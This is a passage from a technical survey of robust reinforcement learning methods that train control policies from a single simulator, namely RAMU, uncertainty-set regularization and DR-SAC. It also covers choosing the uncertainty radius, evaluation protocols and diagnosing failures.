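A program can avoid the second call by computing altered next states from the one it observed. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) does this with a method called RAMU. The engineer specifies a probability distribution over transition models instead of a set of models, and the critic gives more weight to the models with worse outcomes.

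The policy collects data in one training environment in the usual way. For each stored transition from s to s′, the program then computes a target in four steps:

1. It draws five random vectors x, with every coordinate between −0.2 and 0.2.
2. For each vector it computes an altered next state, s + (s′ − s)(1 + x), coordinate by coordinate.
3. It computes the ordinary target, r + γ × (estimated value), for each altered state.
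4. It sorts the five targets from lowest to highest and takes a weighted average.

If the simulated pole tilts from 3 to 4 degrees, the altered angles lie between 3.8 and 4.2 degrees. The weights come from a risk measure, which summarises an uncertain quantity in one number. Queeney and Benosman use the Wang transform, which originated in insurance pricing. With their settings, the lowest target gets a weight of 0.46, and the others get 0.23, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06, in ascending order of target. If the five altered states have values of 5, 6, 7, 7.5 and 8, the weighted average is 5.95. A soft-robust method would use the plain average, 6.7, and robust MPO would use the minimum, 5.

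RAMU doesn't need a random simulator, since the program supplies the variation itself. It also doesn't matter much if an altered state is physically impossible, because the critic only has to assign it a value and the simulator never has to start from it.

#### The equivalent opponent

Queeney and Benosman prove that averaging in this way is equivalent to facing an opponent who reweights the distribution over models, separately for each state and action, within limits set by the risk measure. The resulting Bellman operator is a γ-contraction, so repeated exact updates converge. The weighted average already equals the value under the opponent's best choice, so the program doesn't have to search for a worst-case model.

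This result holds for the exact operator, with no network error and with the whole distribution of models instead of five draws. The program also differs slightly from the definition when the simulator is random. The definition averages over chance outcomes within each model before comparing the models, while the program alters one observed outcome five times and compares the results. On average, the program's target is therefore at least as cautious as the definition's.

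#### Rewards and safety in altered simulators

The experiments used five simulated tasks with safety constraints. At each of an episode's 1,000 steps, the policy earned up to one point of reward and incurred a cost of one for unsafe behaviour, such as moving a joint too fast. The total cost had to stay at or below 100. Each policy trained for a million steps, with five seeds per task. In the tests, Queeney and Benosman changed a pole's length by up to 25 per cent, a walker's torso length by up to two thirds, or a four-legged robot's torso density by up to half, depending on the task.

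| Training method | Policies meeting the safety limit | Reward relative to the ordinary method | Cost relative to the ordinary method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| RAMU with equal weights | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Domain randomisation, same parameter as in the tests | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation, different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
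| An adversary that sometimes takes over the action | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

The percentages combine all tasks and test simulators. RAMU's results were close to the adversary's, and it didn't expose the system to harmful actions during training, which matters if the data come from a real machine. It also met the safety limit slightly more often than domain randomisation that varied the right parameter, though it earned less reward.

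With equal weights, the share of safe policies rose from 51 to 74 per cent, and the cautious weights added another six percentage points, so most of the safety gain does not depend on pessimism. Much of the gain seems to come from training the critic on slightly varied next states, just as much of the gain in Hwang and Hong's experiment came from the random agent.

The weak point is the choice of distribution. Scaling every coordinate's change by up to 20 per cent is simple and needs no knowledge of the robot, but it cannot represent every error. A coordinate that does not change in the simulator stays unchanged after scaling, so the distribution excludes a gust that moves a stationary cart. Doubling the range made policies safer but reduced their reward. Queeney and Benosman list the dependence on the user's choice of distribution and risk measure as a limitation.

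#### A penalty on the value function

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization*, Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022) present an earlier method that also works from stored transitions. They treat each observed next state as the centre of a Gaussian and let the opponent shift that centre. They sample points from the Gaussian and subtract from the critic's target a penalty that depends on the value at each point and on how strongly the shift would change the point's probability. An optional step allows larger shifts in the coordinates to which the value is most sensitive. They built the method into SAC and tested it on the same suite of simulated tasks as RAMU and on a four-legged Unitree A1 robot.

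Their convergence theorem holds only for very small shifts. For a single coordinate and γ = 0.99, the limit is about 1.25 per cent of the Gaussian's standard deviation. The penalty is also more conservative than the stated opponent requires, because the formula effectively lets the opponent choose a different shift for each possible next state. When all next states have the same positive value, no shift can do any harm, but the program still subtracts a positive amount.

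### Learning from a fixed dataset

Sometimes the engineer has only a record of past transitions and cannot run the simulator again. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025) developed *DR-SAC* for this offline setting. It is a robust version of SAC that uses a KL ball and keeps SAC's bonus for randomness.

A KL update computed from one next state is the same as the ordinary update, and in a continuous space a dataset almost never contains two transitions from exactly the same state and action.

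DR-SAC gets the missing next states from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative network that learns to produce plausible next states for a given state and action. Each training step has five parts:

1. The program trains the VAE on a batch of stored transitions.
2. The VAE generates several next states for each state and action in the batch.
3. A second new network, g(s, a), predicts the KL temperature. The program adjusts it with five gradient steps to maximise the average of the dual formula.
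4. The critics move towards r + γ[−g log(average of e^(−V/g)) − gδ], where δ is the radius and the average runs over the generated next states.
5. The policy trains as in ordinary SAC.

The temperature network shortens training because the program does not have to solve a separate optimisation problem for every state and action. Training on a simulated pendulum took 4.7 minutes with the network and 260 minutes with separate optimisation. The two versions were about equally robust to moderate changes in the pendulum.

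#### A proof for finite action sets

Cui and colleagues prove that an exact version of the algorithm converges to the robust optimal policy. This version alternates between two steps. The first applies the robust Bellman operator, a γ-contraction, until it has the robust values of the current policy. The second changes the policy to favour actions with higher robust values, and the proof shows that this never lowers the robust value of any state-action pair. The theorem requires a finite set of actions. It does not cover the continuous actions, neural networks and generated next states used in all the experiments.

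The paper also bounds the loss from an inaccurate VAE, but the bound is far too loose to use. It contains the factor e^(v/b), where v is the largest possible value and b is at most ½ by definition. With rewards between 0 and 1 and no randomness bonus, this factor is at least e²⁰ (about 500 million) when γ = 0.9 and at least e²⁰⁰ when γ = 0.99.

The bound also assumes that the VAE and the simulator can produce exactly the same next states. This fails for the half-cheetah and the robot arm in the experiments, because both run on the deterministic MuJoCo engine. A perfect VAE would always generate the one correct next state for a given state and action, and DR-SAC would become ordinary SAC. DR-SAC differs from SAC in these two tasks only because the VAE is imperfect and generates slightly different next states. Its robustness there therefore depends on errors that the engineer does not directly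 control. On the pendulum, Cui and colleagues tested several sizes of the VAE's internal code, including 1 and 50, and reported that DR-SAC outperformed SAC for sizes from 5 to 20.

#### Results on five tasks

Each dataset contained a million transitions, collected by a trained policy that took random actions 30 or 50 per cent of the time. When the pendulum's length changed by 20 per cent, DR-SAC outperformed SAC by 35 per cent. In a simulated moon landing, it scored 240 points when engine power changed by 20 per cent, while every other method scored less than 180. With 30 per cent less power, it scored 9.8 times as much as SAC, mostly because SAC scored very little. The gain on the half-cheetah was modest. DR-SAC's average reward stayed above 6,300 when the damping of the back leg changed by up to 50 per cent, while SAC's fell below 5,950.

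The main robust competitor was Robust Fitted Q-Iteration (RFQI), which Panaganti and colleagues proposed in 2022 for total variation sets. DR-SAC trained much faster:

| Task | SAC | DR-SAC | RFQI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 2 min | 4 min | 93 min |
| Moon landing | 16 min | 36 min | 238 min |
| Robot arm | 13 min | 32 min | 159 min |

RFQI takes 1,000 gradient steps to fit its thresholds at each update, while DR-SAC takes five to fit its temperatures. Cutting RFQI to five steps reduced its training time on the moon-landing task to 12 minutes, but its score in the unaltered simulator fell from 201 to 176.

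The reward comparison is less reliable than the time comparison. Cui and colleagues tried several radii for DR-SAC, kept the one that gave the best robustness, and used the same value for RFQI. DR-SAC's radius is measured in KL divergence and RFQI's in total variation, so equal values are not comparable, and RFQI might have done better with a radius tuned for it. RFQI and its non-robust counterpart also performed poorly on the unaltered pendulum and half-cheetah. Cui and colleagues suggest that their data collection method may not suit these algorithms.

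### Competing claims to be first

Hwang and Hong write that they developed deep algorithms for model-free robust learning in continuous state spaces "for the first time", but several related methods predate their paper, which they submitted in May 2023. Queeney and Benosman submitted theirs in January 2023, and Zhang and colleagues in July 2022. RFQI also dates from 2022. Robust MPO is older than these three, though it needs several simulators, and robust adversarial training used deep policies and one simulator in 2017. The claim is more plausible if it refers only to contamination sets, because Hwang and Hong found no earlier deep method based on the contamination update and had to build their own for comparison.

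Cui and colleagues claim more narrowly that theirs is the first actor-critic method for distributionally robust offline learning with continuous actions. They acknowledge RFQI as an earlier offline method, but it is not an actor-critic. The dates above are consistent with their claim, but it would not hold without the word "offline", since RAMU and the robust natural actor-critic both appeared in 2023.

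### Simulator calls per step

| Method | Simulator calls per step | Must the simulator return to a given state? | Extra networks | What the opponent may change | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust MPO, for comparison | K, one per model | Yes | None | Which of K models applies | Contraction of the exact update |
| EWoK | N, here 10 or 15 | Yes | None | Next-state probabilities, with a KL penalty | Exact evaluation of a fixed policy in a KL ball |
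| Double-agent learning | 2 | Yes | A pessimistic critic, and a pessimistic policy if actions are continuous | A share R of the probability, within reach of some action | Only the version with a table |
| RAMU | 1 | No | None | Weights on a chosen distribution of models | Equivalence to a robust problem, and contraction |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 | No | None | The centre of a Gaussian around each next state | Convergence for very small shifts |
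| DR-SAC | None after data collection | No | A VAE and a temperature network | Next-state probabilities, within a KL ball | Exact policy iteration with finitely many actions |

Using one simulator avoids building other models, but some algorithms still need extra simulator calls. EWoK needs ten draws per step, more than robust MPO's three. The methods that need only one call rely instead on an assumption about how next states might vary, such as RAMU's 20 per cent range or the Gaussian used by Zhang and colleagues. DR-SAC learns this variation from data, but data from a deterministic system contain none.

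The ability to return to a given state can matter more than the number of simulator calls. EWoK and double-agent learning need repeated draws from the same state. A real robot cannot be returned to exactly the same position and speed, so these two algorithms work only with simulators that can reload a state. RAMU, DR-SAC and the method of Zhang and colleagues can also train on data from a physical machine. Wang, Gadot and colleagues propose combining EWoK with a learned model of the dynamics, which would supply the repeated draws without returning the real system to an earlier state.

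## Setting the radius and testing the policy

With every method so far, the engineer must choose how much error to guard against, and the convergence theorems assume that this choice has already been made. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) points out that robust methods require choosing an uncertainty set in advance, which presumes some knowledge of how the real system will differ from the simulator. An engineer usually has this knowledge in physical units, such as a possible error in the pole's length, but must express it as a distance between probability distributions to use a KL, chi-square or total variation set.

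### From a tolerance to a radius

Suppose the simulator adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to one state variable, and the real next state may be off by 0.05 on average. Let d be the shift divided by the standard deviation, here 0.5. If the real noise has the same spread, the distances between the two models are

KL = d²/2 = 0.125

chi-square = e^(d²) − 1 ≈ 0.28

total variation = 2Φ(d/2) − 1 ≈ 0.20,

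where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The ball must have at least this radius to contain the shifted model. The same shift of 0.05 needs very different radii when the noise changes:

| Standard deviation of the noise | KL | Chi-square | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.031 | 0.064 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.72 | 0.38 |
| 0.025 | 2 | 53.6 | 0.68 |

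Halving the noise quadruples the KL divergence, so a radius copied from another simulator is only meaningful if the noise is the same. The divergence also depends on the number of uncertain variables. If four variables with independent noise each shift by half a standard deviation, it is 0.5. The real noise may also have a different spread from the simulated noise. If it is half as large, the divergence is 0.32 with no shift and 0.44 with the shift of 0.05.

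Radii that cover the same shift can produce very different amounts of caution. If the value changes linearly with the noisy variable, the worst case in the KL ball of radius 0.125 shifts the mean by exactly 0.05, because exponential tilting changes only the mean of a Gaussian. The chi-square ball allows the mean to move by at most 0.053. The total variation ball allows a fifth of the probability to move to the worst state in the whole problem at every step.

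The engineer can measure the shift by starting the nominal simulator and an altered copy from the same states, applying the same actions and comparing the next states. This takes far fewer simulator calls than training on the altered copy. The shift will vary between states, so a single radius has to cover the largest shift. Grand-Clément mentions that models estimated from data can instead use a separate radius for each transition, depending on how often it appears in the data.

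Data from the real machine can replace the altered copy. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), which is about robust optimisation in general, sets the radius to a high quantile of the prediction error divided by its typical size. This can make a KL radius too large, because each error contains noise as well as any shift. Even with a perfect simulator, 5 per cent of the standardised errors in one variable would exceed 1.96 in size, and d²/2 would then give a radius of 1.92. Averaging the errors over similar states and actions before calculating the radius removes most of the noise.

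EWoK, which draws N next states and keeps a low-value one, has a temperature instead of a radius. The implied radius for a batch is the sum of w log(Nw) over the selection probabilities w, and it cannot exceed log N, or 2.30 for ten draws. Wang, Gadot and colleagues trained walkers with action noise of standard deviation 0.2 and tested them with the mean shifted by up to 0.3. At the largest shift, the KL divergence between the test and training distributions of motor commands is 1.125 for one command and 6.75 if all six shift together. Ten draws may therefore be too few to represent the hardest of these tests at any temperature.

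With a transport distance, the engineer can set the radius in the units of the state, so in the example it would be 0.05 whatever the noise. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) uses such a set after training. The method plans ahead with a learned model, pushes each predicted state towards a lower value within the radius, and picks the action that still does well. The engineer can therefore try several radii without retraining. On a hopper with altered torso mass, robustness improved as the radius grew, stayed stable between 0.045 and 0.075, and had declined at 0.12. The method has no formal guarantee, because it uses the ordinary value function instead of the robust one.

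### What a wrong radius costs

*Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (2025) describes choosing the radius for robust decisions in general as a trade-off between miscoverage and regret. If the radius is too small, the real system lies outside the set and the worst-case guarantee does not apply to it, although the policy may still work. If the radius is too large, the policy gives up reward to guard against systems it will never run on.

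For KL sets, a formula gives the effect of the radius on the robust value. A small increase in the radius lowers the worst-case next-state value by the increase times the temperature in the KL dual. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal, 2025) extends this to the whole run, where the robust value falls by γ/(1 − γ) times the average temperature for each unit of radius. In the running example, the temperature is 5 at a radius of about 0.27. If it were 5 everywhere and γ = 0.9, raising the radius by 0.01 would lower the robust value by about 0.45. The formula does not give the loss of reward in the unaltered simulator, which the engineer has to measure.

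It is often better to make the simulator more accurate than to train the policy to tolerate its errors. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) recounts a 2018 project in which randomising the dynamics was not enough to transfer a walking policy to a four-legged robot. The researchers first had to improve the simulator's model of the motors, and then randomised only what remained uncertain. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the same advice for precise or fast tasks, where a policy trained on a wide range of dynamics may be too conservative even on the nominal robot.

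### Raising the radius during training

A large radius is hardest to handle early in training, when the policy cannot yet do the task even in the nominal simulator. Satheesh and colleagues therefore start with a small radius and adjust it after every round:

new ρ = ρ + step size × [2α(target − ρ) − γ/(1 − γ) × average temperature].

The first term in the bracket pulls the radius ρ towards its target, with a strength α that the engineer sets. The second term holds the radius back while extra robustness carries a large penalty. The two terms balance before the radius reaches the target, and the convergence theorem includes a corresponding error term that longer training does not remove.

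The experiments used PPO, SAC and DDPG on four simulated robots, with a target radius of 1, a million training steps and five seeds. The tests replaced some actions with random ones, added noise to the observations, or rescaled physical parameters by up to 10 to 50 per cent. The adaptive schedule was among the best two of seven methods in 154 of 180 comparisons, and its average return was 24.1 per cent above that of the second-strongest method. With PPO on the walker, the returns after rescaling the physical parameters were:

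| Training | Up to 10% | Up to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 1,625 | 611 |
| Radius fixed at a high value | 477 | 293 |
| Radius raised linearly | 896 | 512 |
| Adaptive radius | 2,015 | 636 |

The fixed radius did worse than no robustness at all, even in the tests it was supposed to help with. The adaptive schedule's lead over ordinary PPO almost disappeared under the largest changes. It also lost to a randomly chosen radius in all five parameter tests of DDPG on the hopper. (The paper calls that baseline "domain randomization", but it randomises the radius and leaves the physics alone.)

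These results are probably weak evidence about KL balls. The program uses one next state per update, so an exact KL update would set the temperature to zero and the radius would have no effect. Drawing more next states would not help, because the MuJoCo engine that simulates the robots is deterministic. Since the radius did affect the results, the temperature network's output presumably stayed above zero, which subtracted a learned penalty from each target. Gradually increasing that penalty may well be useful, but a final radius of 1 does not mean that the policy is safe within a KL divergence of 1.

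### A test on held-out changes

To choose between radii, the engineer needs altered simulators, even if training used only one. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Before any tuning, divide the altered simulators into a tuning set and a held-out set. Choose the radius and all other settings on the tuning set only.
2. Sweep each physical parameter from its nominal value to well beyond the expected range, then change several together. Include sensor conditions and delays, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends.
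3. Give every method the same number of simulator calls, counting repeated draws, and the same number of tuning runs.
4. Train each method with many random seeds, ten or more if possible, and test every resulting policy on the same altered simulators.
5. Report the nominal, average and worst return, with the spread across seeds.

At least one test should use a model in the uncertainty set, because the theory's predictions apply only to those models. With noise of 0.1 and a KL radius of 0.125, shifting the mean of the noise by 0.05 gives a model exactly on the edge of the set. If the policy's discounted return under that model is clearly below its estimated robust value, the estimate is too high.

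*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) gives a usable example of fixed test sets. One set keeps every mass within 15 per cent of nominal and every length within 5 per cent. The other changes masses by 15 to 30 per cent and lengths by 5 to 15 per cent. Each set has 15 simulators, the same ones for every algorithm. However, the researchers tested only the best of their training runs, so the results show what an algorithm can achieve with luck but not how often it fails.

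They also found that the ranking of two algorithms can reverse depending on whether the budget is measured in simulator steps or elapsed time. SAC generally learned from fewer simulator steps than PPO, but PPO ran 2,048 simulators in parallel and often produced a good policy sooner. Simulator calls are the right basis for comparing robust methods, but the report should also include elapsed time.

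The average and the worst return can also disagree about which method is best. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, tested policies on a uniform grid over three physical parameters for each of five robots, with ten seeds. They scaled the scores so that ordinary training with an algorithm called TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3, which searches for the worst parameters, gets 1:

| Method | Worst return | Average return |
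|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TD3 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |

RARL, which trains against learned forces, had a better worst case than ordinary training but a worse average. Results varied so much across seeds that many of the individual comparisons are inconclusive. For example, the reported spread around domain randomisation's worst-case score is 1.16, more than twice the score itself.

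The worst return on a large grid also tends to look worse than it is. Suppose a policy is equally good in 1,000 simulators, and the average return over a few episodes in each has a standard error of 10 points. The lowest of the 1,000 averages will typically be about 32 points too low by chance alone. Rerunning the worst few simulators with fresh episodes corrects this.

### Domain randomisation as a baseline

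Domain randomisation trains the policy on transitions that a single-simulator method doesn't have. If it varies the pole's length, the training data include the effect of a longer pole in every state the policy visits. A single-simulator method has only the nominal transitions and a radius, and the radius does not specify that length is the uncertain quantity. Wang, Gadot and colleagues acknowledge that the additional data give domain randomisation an advantage, and Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues attribute the lower performance of nominal-only methods to this difference.

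Domain randomisation can keep its advantage on hard tasks. When Zhang and colleagues compared it with their single-simulator method on a four-legged A1 robot, domain randomisation learned more slowly but still did better at walking. It is therefore a demanding baseline, and a single-simulator method that only comes close to it may be the better choice when nobody knows which parameter is wrong. To test that case, the comparison should include a second version of domain randomisation that varies a different parameter from the one changed in the test.

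The width of the randomisation baseline also needs tuning, because comparing a robust method with a baseline at one arbitrary width could make the method look better than it is. Hamed and colleagues trained with four widths of randomisation and found that wider ranges often did no better, even when only the wider ranges included the test simulators. On a task where a robot finger spins an object, the narrowest range did well on test simulators that lay entirely outside it.

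### When a learned opponent runs the test

Some tests train an opponent to find a policy's weaknesses, so the result depends on how well the opponent was trained. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (September 2026) trained six kinds of robust policy and attacked each with the same 432 opponents, which differed only in their training settings. The strongest 5 per cent of opponents against each policy overlapped little with the strongest against the others. An opponent tuned against one algorithm may therefore be weak against another and make it look robust.

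They also show that a policy can rank above others on mean or median return over all the attacks even though some attacks defeat it completely. They recommend reporting the minimum return and the average over the worst few per cent. Evaluating six methods this thoroughly took about 8,292 CPU-hours per task.

These opponents falsify the policy's observations but do not change the physics, so the numbers do not transfer to altered dynamics. The warning still applies to any dynamics test with a trained opponent, such as the one that applies forces in RARL, because the opponent's strength also depends on training settings. A fixed grid of masses and lengths avoids this problem because it has no opponent to train. The worst point on the grid may differ between policies, so the engineer should find it separately for each one.

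Scores against different opponents are not comparable. On the half-cheetah, RARL's policy scored about −74 against its own opponent, while a policy trained against disturbed actions scored about 10,990 against its own. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues caution against ranking the methods by these scores, because the two opponents had different powers.

### Signs of failure

| What the engineer observes | Likely cause | What to check |
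|---|---|---|
| Changing the radius has no effect | A KL or chi-square set around a deterministic simulator, or only one next state per update | Whether repeated draws from one state and action differ |
| Values fall as the radius grows, but the actions stay the same | A penalty that is equal for all actions, as with contamination | Whether ordinary training with a smaller discount factor gives the same policy |
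| The robot barely moves, and nominal return is low | The radius is too large or the temperature too low | Return at several smaller radii |
| Return inside the set is below the estimated robust value | Bias from small batches, or a poorly fitted critic | Larger batches, and values in rarely visited states |
| Values grow without limit while the training loss stays small | The fit undoes the robust update | The same run with a radius of zero |
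| Return collapses at one setting between two that work | A gap between the models used in training | A finer sweep around that setting |
| Random disturbances work as well as worst-case ones | The benefit comes from varied data | Ordinary training with the same amount of variation |
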